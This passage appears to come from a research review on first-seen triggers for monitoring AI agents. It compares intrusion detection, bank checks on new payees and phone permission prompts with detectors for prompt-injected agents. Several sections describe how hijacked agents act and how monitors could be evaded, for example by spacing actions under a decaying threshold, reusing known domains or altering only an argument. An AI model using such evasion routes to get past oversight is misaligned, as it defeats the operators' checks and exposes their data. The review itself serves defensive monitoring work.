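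More elaborate models don't necessarily do better than a plain first-seen rule. Garchery and Granitzer (2020), in *ADSAGE*, trained a neural network to tell real log-ins from fake ones made by replacing the destination at random. They compared it with a rule that flags a user who logs in from a computer they did not use during the training period. They assumed that investigators examine the most suspicious users each day, and averaged recall over every possible number of users examined, up to a maximum. When the maximum was all 12,000 users on the Los Alamos network, the rule scored 0.89 and the neural network 0.88, where guessing would score about 0.5. When the maximum was 1,000 users a day, which is still far more than most security teams could investigate, both scored about 0.25.

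### New log-ins, new recipients and new websites

User-behavior analytics applies the same comparison to many kinds of activity at once. Garchery and Granitzer tested simple first-seen rules on synthetic records of about 4,000 office workers, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had generated to study insider threats. One culprit in the test data looked for a new job and copied company data to a thumb drive. Another logged in to a colleague's machine, searched for interesting files and emailed them home.

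With budgets of up to 400 employees a day, a rule for unfamiliar computers scored 0.62 on the threats visible in log-ins. A rule for unfamiliar email recipients scored 0.11 on those visible in email, and a rule for unfamiliar web domains scored 0 on those visible in web browsing. Guessing would score 0.05. The figures are rough because they rest on very few culprits, but their order makes sense, since office workers tend to use the same computer every day, write to new people fairly often and visit new websites constantly. The trigger on the invoice agent's email addresses resembles the rule for recipients, which did only a little better than guessing here. That rule should do better on an agent that writes only to suppliers.

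Canale ran a much larger comparison on a simulated company with 200 employees and 23 software services. The company produced about 415,000 events a day in 35 kinds of log. In each of ten runs, the simulator inserted 52 attacks of 26 types, along with harmless events that resembled them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups. The monitoring software used the baselines described earlier, which flag new pairs and unusual volumes.

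These baselines caught 56% of the attacks, with 317 false positives a day. When reviewers looked only at the highest-scoring alerts, to keep false positives to ten a day, they caught only 7%. This is probably because most of the baselines produce a yes-or-no result, which gives little basis for ranking one new pair above another.

The baselines caught every attack that consisted of an unknown device or of one service calling another for the first time. They did worst on attacks that misused services and machine accounts, catching 38%. Some of these attacks stole data in bulk through an account that normally read the same database, so only the amount was new. Canale later added separate baselines for each hour of the day, covering the number of rows each account reads from each table and the data copied between sites. As part of a larger detection system, these caught 29 of 39 such thefts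 without adding false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about the nightly backups and missed most thefts that copied data between sites.

### Discounting common signals and combining rare ones

Adding more detectors catches more attacks but also increases false alarms. Hofmeyr and colleagues explained that when detectors are independent, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their individual chances, while their false alarms add up. Three detectors that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss under 3%, but reviewers would get three times as many false alarms as from one detector.

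Canale instead treated each alarm as a signal, and alerted reviewers only when enough signals accumulated on the same person, device or service. Each of these has a risk r between 0 and 1. A signal with weight w changes it to

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals that each weigh 0.5 pass the alert threshold of 0.7 if they arrive close together, as in the earlier example of two new domains. But the risk from each signal halves every six hours. If an account connects from an unknown laptop at 9 a.m. and reads an unfamiliar dataset at 3 p.m., the first signal has faded to 0.25 and the combined risk is only 0.625, so an intruder could stay under the threshold by spacing out their actions.

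A longer memory would catch more intruders who act slowly, but it also lets more harmless anomalies accumulate. When Canale raised the halving time from one hour to 24, false positives rose from about 10 a day to 120, and recall within the ten-a-day budget fell from 56% to 33%.

The system gives a signal less weight the more often its rule fires. The table shows the effect of this weighting separately from the effect of combining signals.

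| Method in Canale's simulation | False positives a day | Recall | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures of known attacks | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Unusual sequences of events | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Baselines for each person, device or service | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Combined signals without the discount | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Combined signals with the discount | 30 | 62% | 49% |
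| The same, with exceptions tuned to the company | 11 | 63% | 63% |

Combining signals alone raised recall within the budget only from 7% to 10%. Adding the discount raised it to 49%, so most of the improvement came from knowing how often each rule fires. The improvement can't be attributed to novelty alone, because the combined systems also used hand-written rules about suspicious behavior. The tuned system in the last row caught 90% of the attack types that existed when Canale finalized the rules, but only 22% of the types added afterwards.

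Combining signals also requires knowing which ones belong together. The software used a list of the company's devices to link each laptop's events to its owner. Without that list, false positives rose from 31 to 51 a day, because a laptop and its owner's account could each set off an alert over the same events.

Some attacks leave traces on several accounts and machines. One version of the system therefore passed 40% of each signal's weight to directly linked people, devices and services. It did not pass risk through anything with more than 150 links, since a server that everybody uses would spread risk to the whole company. On attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, sharing weight this way raised recall within the budget from 62% to 81%.

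The discount can also make a useful rule ineffective. One of Canale's rules fires when a program runs that nobody in the company has run before, which is often how malicious software first appears. In a test with no new harmless software, the combined system caught 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. With 300 new harmless programs a day, including updates and developers' own builds, it caught 5%. At 300 firings a day, a signal with the top score of 1 has a weight of only about 0.03.

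A model that classified the program files themselves, a harm monitor of the kind described in the first section, caught 95% of these attacks with fewer than two false positives a day. But false positives rose to 57 a day when the harmless software came from development tools that were missing from the model's training data.

### Results on real logs

Canale describes the simulation's favorable results as best cases. The simulated company keeps every log, and each event carries the identifiers needed to link it to a person, device or service. Its employees also behave much more alike than real employees do, which makes unusual behavior easier to spot.

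The Los Alamos logs are a harder test of the same methods because they record only log-ins. After a first week of learning, 509,128 new links appeared on the network, and 511 came from the red team. A reviewer picking new links at random would have to check about 1,000 to find one from the attack. Sorting the new links by how many links each machine already had helped a little, with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with at least 0.90 in the simulation.

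Canale's baselines caught 37% of the red team's 169 attack cases in these logs but produced 32,000 false positives a day. The system that combined and discounted signals raised only about three alerts a day, all of them false. New links were so common that the system gave each one almost no weight, and no other kind of log could support them. Garchery and Granitzer's rule scored 0.89 on the same network, but the difference is mainly in the measure, since their score includes budgets large enough to investigate every user.

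Canale also used logs from a real server that researchers had attacked in a US defense research program. The logs contain 41 million events over 11 days, and the analysis covered three attacks. Baselines that flagged anything new caught all three but raised 51,000 false positives a day. At three minutes each, checking those would take more than 300 people working full time. With the discount, the combined systems raised between 12 and 20 false positives a day and missed all three attacks. Without the discount, a system that passed risk between linked programs and files caught all three at 109 false positives a day. No method caught any attack when limited to ten false positives a day.

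Plain novelty did best on another set of invented insider records from Carnegie Mellon, with about 1,000 employees and 70 culprits. The baselines caught 89% of the culprits at 291 false positives a day and 53% within the budget of ten. The discounted system caught 30%. It did clearly better than plain baselines in Canale's own simulation, worse on these records, and no better within the budget on either set of real logs. A company that copied the system for its agents would have little reason to expect the 49% from the simulation.

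### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

How well a novelty trigger works will depend heavily on the agent's role, and many agents have narrower roles than the people in these studies. The invoice agent uses four tools for one job, so it resembles a mail server more than an office worker, and its harmless new actions should be rare. A research agent is closer to an employee browsing the web, and a rule that flags new domains would probably do as badly on it as on the office workers.

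An agent's action history can also be fuller than the Los Alamos records, which show who logged in where but not what they did next. It can include each tool used, its arguments and the response. One rule can then flag a new recipient and another an unusually large attachment, so the two signals can support each other.

However, the log needs to be complete. In Canale's test, the combined system found all 23 cases of a service calling another service in a new way when it had a count of every call. It found 19 when detailed records of one call in 1,024 replaced that count, even though the company's other logs were still available. An agent's history can also be incomplete, because if the agent writes and runs a script that contacts fifty websites, the history may contain only a single tool call.

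The greatest difference from monitoring employees is that an agent's account has no person with stable habits behind it. An employee's job, laptop and working hours change slowly. An agent's behavior depends on its model, its instructions and whoever is using it, and any of these can change within a minute even when there is no intruder. Hofmeyr and colleagues built each baseline for a particular version and configuration of a program. By that standard, an agent with a new model or new instructions may need a new baseline, even if it keeps the same name and account.

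An attack on an agent can also leave fewer traces. A thief using an employee's password may log in from an unknown laptop or a distant city, and Canale's baselines caught attacks from unknown devices every time. A hijacked agent keeps running on the same servers, with the same account and software, so a novelty trigger has to rely on which tools the agent uses, what it sends and where, and the order of its actions.

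## First-use checks in payments and phone permissions

Banks and phone makers already pause some first-time actions to ask somebody about them. A bank may hold a customer's first transfer to a new payee, and a phone asks its owner before an app uses the camera for the first time. The intrusion detectors in the previous section mostly alerted specialists after the event. In payments and phone permissions, an ordinary person is asked while the action waits, so these checks are better evidence on the fourth premise, that review can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

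### Profiles of customers' accounts

Mobile phones of the 1990s regularly broadcast two identification numbers without encryption. A thief could record the numbers with fairly cheap equipment and program them into another phone, and the phone company would then bill the customer for the thief's calls. Since the numbers were genuine, the company had to look for calls that were unusual for the customer.

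Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, automated the design of customer profiles used to detect fraud. A rule-learning program first searches a large database of customers' transactions for signs of fraud. The system then builds a monitor for each sign, which learns how much of that behavior is normal for each customer and measures departures from it. A last component learns to combine the monitors' signals into an alarm.

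Suppose the first step shows that long calls at night often come from copied phones. The monitor might then record almost no such calls for an office worker and about forty minutes of them for a night-shift nurse. Thirty minutes would be suspicious on the office worker's account but not on the nurse's. As with a novelty trigger, the customer's history determines what is unusual, but here past fraud cases determine which behavior to track. Without those cases, an engineer might have tracked calls to new numbers, which honest customers make all the time.

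A method that learns from confirmed fraud mainly finds kinds of fraud that have happened before. The alternative is to look for accounts that behave oddly, without knowing which ones are fraudulent. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) does this by comparing each credit card account with others that have behaved like it. It assumes that these accounts will go on behaving alike, and flags any that departs strongly from its group. If a customer spends twice as much as usual in December, a profile of that customer alone would raise an alarm, but the peer group has probably doubled its spending too, so the account wouldn't stand out. For the same reason, peer groups are useful when normal spending drifts over time.

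### The first payment to a new payee

Two kinds of fraud typically send money to an account that the customer has never paid before. In remote banking fraud, a criminal gets into the customer's account and transfers money out. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the customer into making the transfer. The bank can expose remote banking fraud by calling the customer, who knows nothing about the payment, but a customer caught in APP fraud will confirm it.

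The second kind is far more common in Britain. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, counts 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025 in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, with losses of £576.4 million, compared with 37,646 cases and £104.4 million for remote banking fraud. The Reserve Bank of India describes a similar pattern in its discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), calling account takeovers negligible and most fraud authorized. The bank also compares other countries' checks with a delay it proposed for India.

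| Country | What sets off the check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A first transfer to a new payee, digital banking on a new device, or a reset of important credentials | At least 12 hours in which the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments |
| Sweden | A new payee, or an unusually large or atypical payment | Extra confirmation, limits or a waiting period, depending on the bank |
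| United Kingdom | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | A hold of up to 72 hours while the bank investigates |
| India, as proposed in April 2026 | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more, unless the customer has approved the payee or the payment in advance | One hour in which the customer can cancel |

Singapore's rule is the closest to a pure novelty trigger, because it applies whether or not the bank suspects anything. A British bank must first suspect something, though a new payee can contribute to that suspicion. India's proposal is triggered by the amount, but it exempts payees on the customer's approved list. That list works like a baseline written by the customer instead of one learned from past payments.

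The amount threshold would exempt many harmless payments from the check while still covering nearly all the money lost to fraud. According to the Reserve Bank of India, transfers above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. The proposal also exempts payments to merchants, even new ones, because card and payment networks usually have a procedure for reversing them. Transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard, so stopping fraudulent ones beforehand is more important.

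A delay can help even if no one reviews the payment. Fraudsters keep victims under constant pressure to stop them from thinking, and an hour's wait may be enough for a victim to have doubts or talk to someone. A delay alone wouldn't help an AI agent, because a planted instruction stays in its context however long it waits. A person or another program would have to examine the action in the meantime.

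### How much fraud involves a first payment

UK Finance's breakdowns of APP fraud by scam type, payment system and banking channel don't show whether the victim had paid the recipient before. Its counts of cases and payments do allow a rough estimate of how many fraudulent payments were the first to a recipient. The 248,070 cases involved 519,433 payments, or about two each. If every victim paid a single account that was new to them, 48% of the payments were first payments, and a check on new payees would not have applied to the other 52%.

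The share varies greatly by type of scam. In a purchase scam, the victim pays for goods that never arrive, usually in one or two payments. Under the same assumption, about 67% of these payments were first payments. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments each, so about 10% were first payments. The true shares could be higher, because some fraudsters have their victims pay several accounts in turn.

Romance fraudsters also tend to ask for smaller amounts first. A check on the first payment then covers a modest sum, perhaps for a visa or a flight, and the larger payments go to a payee who is no longer new. An attacker could use the same tactic on the invoice agent, having it send a harmless file to a new domain before asking it to send the supplier list there.

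### What warnings and delays achieve

The clearest evidence on warnings comes from an online experiment, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023). In a simulated banking app, 8,958 British adults completed three payment tasks: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could spot. Participants earned rewards for making the legitimate payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

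Among participants who saw warnings like those banks already used, 22% made the fraudulent payment. Adding messages about how much they could lose cut that share by about a fifth, but the messages had no significant effect when the fraudulent payment came third. Showing warnings only on risky payments did not significantly reduce fraud. The best version combined these targeted warnings with prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank, and only 4% of participants who saw it made the fraudulent payment.

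The buttons also reduced legitimate payments, from 57% to 50%. A third of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, and the trade-off would be worse where fraud is rarer. If the same effects held in a bank where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, then out of 100,000 payments the buttons would prevent 18 fraudulent ones and stop or delay about 7,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 390 for each fraud prevented. Akesson and colleagues think they may have overestimated the effect on legitimate payments, because they had told participants that some requests might be fraudulent. Even if the true effect were a tenth as large, the buttons would still stop or delay about 39 legitimate payments for each fraud prevented.

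Those numbers are a reason to ask rarely. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that removing warnings from low-risk payments could make the remaining ones more effective, because people who see a warning every time learn to click past it. A check on new payees partly does this, since it doesn't interrupt regular payments.

Results from real banks are harder to interpret. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, quotes a National Australia Bank official on its page *Scam prevention its about the journey and the destination* as saying that in six months, customers abandoned more than $195 million of payments after real-time alerts. The official did not say how much of that would have gone to scammers, and the experiment suggests that some of it was legitimate.

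In Britain, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined what happened after October 2024, when a new rule made payment firms refund most scam victims. Eight firms had introduced holds or pauses for payments they considered high-risk, and about 15 had changed their warnings. Losses on the domestic payments covered by the rule fell by an estimated £73 million a year, and scams fell from about 23,300 to 20,400 a month. But the firms supplied no comparable data on how often they held payments or how many of those payments were legitimate.

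UK Finance, meanwhile, reports that total APP losses rose from £459.7 million in 2023 to £576.4 million in 2025. The two sets of figures cover different things. UK Finance includes international payments, on which annual losses rose by £39 million over those two years. People in the industry told Frontier Economics that fraudsters may be switching to routes with fewer controls. The evaluation also left out scams that victims took more than six months to report, while UK Finance counts investment scams that probably began years ago. Companies with agents would face a similar risk of switching if a novelty trigger covered email but not, for example, file sharing.

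None of these results isolates the effect of novelty. The experiment varied warnings and buttons, not whether the payee was new, and British firms changed their monitoring, warnings and staffing around the same time. The results show that interrupting people can prevent fraud, but not how much a bank gains by interrupting them specifically at the first payment to a payee.

### Asking once on a phone

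Phones apply first-use checks more strictly than banks do. Under a system called ask on first use, the phone prompts its owner for permission when an app first tries to use a protected resource, such as location data or the contact list. It stores the answer and applies it to that app's later requests for the same resource. In effect, each new pair of app and resource triggers a review by the owner.

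Asking for permission at the moment of use has an advantage over asking at installation, because the owner can see what the app is doing and infer why it might need the data. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) lists 12 permissions that earlier researchers wanted phones to grant this way, including one for seeing nearby Wi-Fi networks. But the phone stores the owner's answer and keeps applying it after the situation changes.

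In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), the computer scientist Primal Wijesekera and colleagues examined the circumstances in which apps request permissions in everyday use. They drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which implies that permission systems should focus on flows of information that people would not expect. According to *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the context of the request, the requester's role and the type of data. No permission system in use at the time took all three into account.

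The aim of the field study was to let a phone tell appropriate requests from inappropriate ones, even when the same app asks for the same type of data. One promising clue was whether the app was visible on the screen. Suppose a map app reads the owner's location 10 times while the owner is looking at the map and 90 times in the background. The first request comes while the map is open, so the owner allows it. If the owner objects to background tracking, that single answer is wrong for 90 of the 100 uses.

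How well a first answer predicts later wishes depends on how consistent those wishes are for each app. Let d be the share of requests that the owner would refuse if asked every time, and let r be the correlation between what the owner wants at the first request and at a later one. If first requests are otherwise typical, the stored answer is wrong for a later request with probability

2d(1 − d)(1 − r)

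If d is 20% and there is no correlation, the error rate is 32%. Allowing everything without asking would be wrong 20% of the time, so asking once does better only if r is above 0.375. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why a permission prompt can seem to give people control and still misrepresent what they want.

The phone could store more context with each answer and ask again when the context changes. For the map app, one extra question about background use would remove all 90 errors. But each yes-or-no fact about the context can double the number of questions. If 30 apps each use four protected resources, the owner has to answer 120 questions. Storing whether the app is visible raises the maximum to 240, and storing five such facts raises it to 3,840. Another proposal, access control gadgets, ties access to particular elements on the screen. For example, an app might get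 the camera only when the owner presses a camera button, since pressing it shows that the owner wants to use the camera.

Agents raise the same problem. If a reviewer allows the invoice agent to email a payment notice to a new supplier, a trigger that stores only the domain will treat every later email to that supplier as approved, including one with the full supplier list attached. The engineer can also store the kind of file and the task, but this will produce more alerts. Buttons like the camera's would rarely help, because people use agents so that they don't have to press anything.

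### What makes these checks easier than overseeing an agent

Banks learn about many of their mistakes from victims' complaints. British consumers made around 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), and from each confirmed case a bank learns which payments it should have stopped. It may learn this late, since victims of investment scams can take a long time to realize that the investment is fake. But a company whose agent has leaked a supplier list may never find out, because the company still has the list.

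Payment losses can also be refunded. Firms returned 88% of the money victims lost in those 18 months, and the rule requires refunds of up to £85,000 per claim. Only 108 refundable claims exceeded that limit in the first year among the firms Frontier Economics studied. The refunds mostly move the loss from the customer to the payment firms, since the firms that received the stolen money sent back only about 16% of it. Still, refunds let a bank accept a check that misses some fraud. Nobody can refund leaked data, so an agent's operator has more reason to stop a doubtful action before it happens.

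The third advantage is that a payment provider can ask the account holder, who usually knows what the payment is for. A phone owner is an even better judge, because the right answer to a permission prompt depends largely on what the owner prefers. But an agent's user may be asleep when the question arrives, or may not know why the agent needs a particular website. Whether an action is harmful may also depend on things the user can't see, such as who controls the website.

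### Victims who approve the payment

A victim of APP fraud has the right password, the usual phone and full authority over the account, and wants the payment to go through. When the bank asks about the payment, the victim already believes the fraudster's story. Payment firms rejected only 3% of refund claims because the customer had not taken enough care, which suggests that most victims were honestly deceived, though the standard of care may be lenient. The Reserve Bank of India warned in its own proposal that fraudsters may persuade victims to bypass the delay by putting the payee or the payment on the approved list.

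A check works better if it gives the customer information that the fraudster did not supply. British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a criminal who sends a false invoice in a real supplier's name, because the account will belong to somebody else. It does little against a fake seller who gives the account's real name. Losses in 2025 fit this pattern, with invoice and impersonation scams falling to record lows while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. The name check may be only part of the reason, since UK Finance credits prevention and customer education in general.

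In its April paper, the Reserve Bank of India also suggested that customers aged 70 or over and people with disabilities name a trusted person, who would have to approve transfers above ₹50,000. The trusted person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the customer. By November, Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported that the bank had dropped the mandatory one-hour delay but kept the trusted-person proposal. The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that the new draft rules would let customers choose someone to approve transfers within an hour, starting in 2027.

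A hijacked agent is in much the same position as these victims. It acts through its own account, and if a monitoring program asks why it is emailing a new domain, it may explain in good faith that it is following instructions in the invoice. A human reviewer who sees only that explanation and the forged invoice could easily approve the email. Calling the supplier on a number from the company's own records would give the reviewer information that the attacker did not write.

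## Do hijacked agents do things that are new to them?

A novelty trigger can catch a hijacked agent only if the attacker's goal requires something the agent hasn't done before. Researchers have tested many detectors on records of hijacked agents, but most were trained on labeled attacks, and few compared an agent's actions with its own past. The tests suggest that the evidence of a hijacking is often in the contents of a tool call, so checking the tool against a list of known ones would miss it.

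### What a hijacking changes in the history

An attacker's instructions can change five things in an agent's history.

| What changes | What the invoice agent might do | Baseline that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Delete supplier records with a tool it has never used | The tools it has used |
| A destination | Email the supplier list to an unknown domain | The domains it has written to |
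| The order of calls | Confirm an invoice without first checking the order on file | Its usual sequences of calls |
| Another argument | Enter the attacker's bank account for a regular supplier | The account numbers it has entered |
| Only the content returned | Approve a fake invoice because a tampered database returned a fake order | The responses it usually receives |

A destination is also an argument, but monitors tend to keep a separate list of destinations because stolen data has to go somewhere. If the engineer lists domains and a few of the company's smaller suppliers use Gmail, then gmail.com is one of the 140 known domains, and an attacker only has to open a Gmail account to avoid an alert. A list of full addresses would flag the attacker's address, but it would also raise an alert whenever a supplier hired a new bookkeeper.

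Longer attacks give a trigger more chances to fire. In the logs examined in *AgentTracer* (2026), which traces planted instructions through an agent's records, attacks averaged three tool calls and ranged from one to eight. If each call had an independent 30% chance of being new to the agent, about 66% of three-call attacks would include a new call. But real calls are not independent, and an attacker who knows the agent's routine may use only calls that fit it. The early calls may also look harmless. Of the first malicious calls that Shavit's task check flagged, 22% only read the user's own data, such as by searching the mailbox.

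Some hijackings leave no new action to compare with the baseline. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks that affect only what the agent tells its user, such as a false summary of an email or a link to a fake login page. In these attacks the agent makes no harmful tool call, so the system has nothing to block. Other planted instructions are meant to stop the agent from finishing its task. The sign is then a missing call, which a first-seen rule can't detect.

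A detector that examines the whole run might notice such a failure. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find runs in which an agent fails, repeats itself or carries on after the job is done. The model scored 82% on macro-F1, which averages performance on normal and faulty runs, and 54% on a stricter test that required finding the faulty step. But the researchers made the faulty runs by inserting ordinary mistakes into good ones, so the results don't show how well the model would detect a hijacking.

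### How much tool names reveal

Zavrak measured how much of the evidence lies in the choice of tools and how much in the content of the calls. The data came from RAS-Eval, a public collection of 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked agent sessions over 80 tasks, such as setting alarms, managing files and searching the web. The attacks altered a tool's input, its output, or both.

One detector used only metadata (the tool names, the length of each response and a fingerprint of the arguments). Another used the same kind of neural network but took embeddings of the arguments and responses as input. Both were trained on sessions labeled as harmless or attacked. On tasks not in the training data, the metadata detector had an AUROC of 0.64 and the content detector had 0.917.

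Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, did even better. The best one reached 0.975 on the content embeddings, catching 93% of attacked sessions and flagging 7% of harmless ones. It received only the average and maximum of the embeddings over each session, so it had no information about the order of the calls. Detecting most attacks in this data evidently didn't depend on an unusual choice or order of tools.

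The metadata detector looked much better under a more common kind of test. When Zavrak assigned sessions to the training and test data at random, a similar network reached an AUROC of 0.90 on metadata alone. The same tasks then appeared in both sets, and different tasks use different tools, so the detector could identify a task by its tools and predict the label that task's sessions usually had in training. For example, if nearly every training session that set an alarm was an attack, the detector could flag all alarm-setting sessions and usually be right, without having learned anything about attacks that would help it on a new task.

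This inflation depends on the benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on counts of each tool's use, and it performed almost the same on familiar tasks (AUROC 0.78) as on new ones (0.79). In their data, all tasks in an area such as banking share one set of tools, so the detector can't identify the task from the tool names.

A baseline is meant to remember an agent's usual tasks, which is useful when the agent repeats the same few. The invoice agent's baseline could therefore do better than 0.64. But 0.90 isn't a reliable estimate of its performance, because the detector with that score had also learned from labeled attacks on the same tasks, and a company would rarely have such labeled examples.

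### Attacks that change only an argument

The content detector caught 87% of attacked sessions when both inputs and outputs were altered and 82% when only outputs were, but 37% when only an input was. The 37% comes from 57 sessions in a single split of the data, so the true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 50%.

Zavrak suggests that replacing one value, such as a file path, changes the embedding so little that the result looks like normal variation. A first-seen rule with exact matching might catch more of these attacks, but it would also flag every harmless new path, and the study doesn't show how many there would be.

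These results bear on novelty triggers only indirectly, because the detectors were trained on thousands of labeled attacks, while a novelty trigger learns only what the agent usually does. Zavrak first trained a network on harmless sessions before giving it any labels. With 5% of the labels, its AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.71 for a network that skipped the first step. But that step taught the network to match altered copies of the same session, not to score how unfamiliar a session is.

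The finding about metadata probably applies to novelty triggers too. If a detector trained on both hijacked and normal sessions can barely tell them apart by tool names, a trigger that reads only tool names has little information to distinguish them. An agent's own history could still help, because the detectors pooled sessions from eight AI models and had no separate baseline for any one agent.

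The high scores for content may be partly an artifact. All the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted one AI model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the detector may have learned that model's writing style. On a second collection, with 999 short sessions, the best AUROC was only 0.78.

Abbasi and colleagues found a similar weakness in two other benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Shavit also used, five fixed phrases from the attackers' text appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless ones, so a detector could score almost perfectly by recognizing them. None of the detectors they trained on the other benchmark did better than guessing on AgentDojo.

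### A false-positive rate from fifteen sessions

Zavrak cites an earlier detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless activity. The figure, from Del Rosario (2025), *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, is correct but rests on only 15 harmless records of agent activity. The detector called ten of them malicious and the other five suspicious, so it recognized none as harmless. With so few records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. The detector also called only 9 of 15 attacks malicious, one fewer than the number of harmless records it called malicious.

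The detector was a language model that Del Rosario had trained on security material, although Zavrak's comparison lists it as a tree ensemble. Del Rosario estimated that 90% of that material concerned attacks. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified this as data theft. Del Rosario then told the model that most company workflows are harmless and gave this workflow as an example, but the overall scores didn't change.

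The 66.7% is almost no evidence about first-seen rules, because the model had no baseline of what each agent normally did. A baseline could have shown that the agent emails the same report to the same manager every Monday, so this failure is, if anything, a mild argument for keeping one.

### Learning a fixed workflow

*TraceAegis* is closer to a novelty trigger because it learns only from harmless runs. Its developers built two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that routes purchase requests through a company. They recorded 1,300 harmless runs of each.

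The program first sorts an agent's tools into levels by the order in which the agent uses them. The clinic agent gets a list of valid symptom words, asks for recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each department. It may contact orthopedics and psychiatry in either order, so those two tools share a level. The program then cuts each run into paths that contain one tool from each level. A patient sent to two departments produces two paths.

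Next, a language model summarizes the circumstances in which each path occurred. It might note, for example, that patients with knee or arm pain went to orthopedics. When a new run arrives, the program flags it if any path is missing from the record. This is a first-seen rule for the order of calls. If every path is familiar, the language model checks whether the circumstances fit. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would fail this check, even though many patients go there.

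The developers report results as F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 was 0.96 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing, although the paper's introduction swaps these figures. With the weakest of five language models, the scores fell to 0.81 and 0.74.

The results for each type of attack are more informative about novelty. In each scenario, 150 harmful runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and another 150 followed a familiar sequence but with the wrong content.

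| Harmful runs caught, out of 150 | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sequence | 140 to 143 | 150 |
| Familiar sequence, wrong content | 137 to 149 | 64 to 130 |

The ranges cover the five language models. Unfamiliar sequences were easy to catch whichever model the program used. Detection of familiar sequences with the wrong content depended much more on the model, at least in purchasing. The published precision implies that the DeepSeek version flagged about 3% of harmless clinic runs and 7% of harmless purchasing runs. At that rate, a purchasing agent that handled 200 requests a day would trigger about 14 false alarms daily.

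These results probably generalize to agents with equally rigid jobs, but not much further. The harmless runs averaged about five calls in the clinic and nine in purchasing, and they followed the same stages every time, so few normal paths are still unseen after 1,300 runs. The method would suit the invoice agent well, because that agent always reads, looks up, checks and confirms. An open-ended research agent might take an unfamiliar path on most days.

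The developers also designed the harmful runs to break the order or the meaning of a workflow, the two things the program checks. A hijacker who changed only a supplier's bank account number could keep the usual order and circumstances, and might pass both checks.

In a further test, an internal team at a technology company attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in code. In one attack, a tampered configuration file made the agent write its report before running the test that the report should have covered. The program caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. This is evidence that a hijacking can disturb the order of calls in software that a company uses. However, the agent again had a fixed workflow of five stages, the attacks ran in an isolated environment, and the developers give no false-positive rate.

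### New to the task but familiar to the agent

Shavit ran the most direct comparison between checking an agent's calls against its usual behavior and checking them against its current task. The test used 12 simulated users, and one detector learned each user's habits from 24 harmless sessions. Shavit then replaced one or two tasks in other sessions with hijacked versions. When set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the behavioral detectors caught 7% to 12% of the malicious ones, while guessing would catch 5%. Checking each call against a plan for the current task caught 76%.

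The main reason may be that a call can be wrong for the task but routine for the agent. In Shavit's data, the strictest version of the task check blocked 81% of malicious calls because the tool was outside the plan or came too early. But the user's other tasks may need the same tools, so the agent's history would already contain calls to them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some behavior is anomalous only relative to the task's purpose.

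For an agent with a single job, the two comparisons are nearly the same. The invoice agent does the same task every morning, so its history works much like a plan learned from experience. This could explain why learning from past runs worked so well in the clinic and so badly for general office assistants.

Novelty also worked poorly as a signal in the office test. Shavit's behavioral detectors summarize the last 20 calls, so one extra email changes email's share by only 5 percentage points, and the summary doesn't list recipients. The detector with each user's history did better when another person took over partway through a session, because the change lasted. It caught 24% of that person's calls.

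A hijacking is usually much shorter than that. The logs in *AgentTracer* contain about 3,000 normal calls for each attack call, and at that rate the invoice agent's 6,000 calls would include two attack calls. Averaging over many calls hides so few. A first-seen rule checks each call separately, so one new recipient triggers it no matter how many normal emails surround it.

### Checking where a value came from

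Sequeira and colleagues built a system that uses novelty much like a trigger for closer review. For each argument in a tool call, the system records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted tool or text that outsiders could have written. A first check compares the order of calls and the sources of their arguments with patterns from earlier runs. It allows some actions, blocks others and passes unclear ones on for further checking.

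A second check then allows an action if its sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. If a value is new, a language model compares the action with the user's request. A new value therefore triggers closer review but doesn't block the action by itself.

On AgentDojo and a second set of simulated tasks, the whole system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. Those figures combine all three checks, and the first can block an action by itself, so they don't show how many injections involved a new value or how many the second check would have caught alone.

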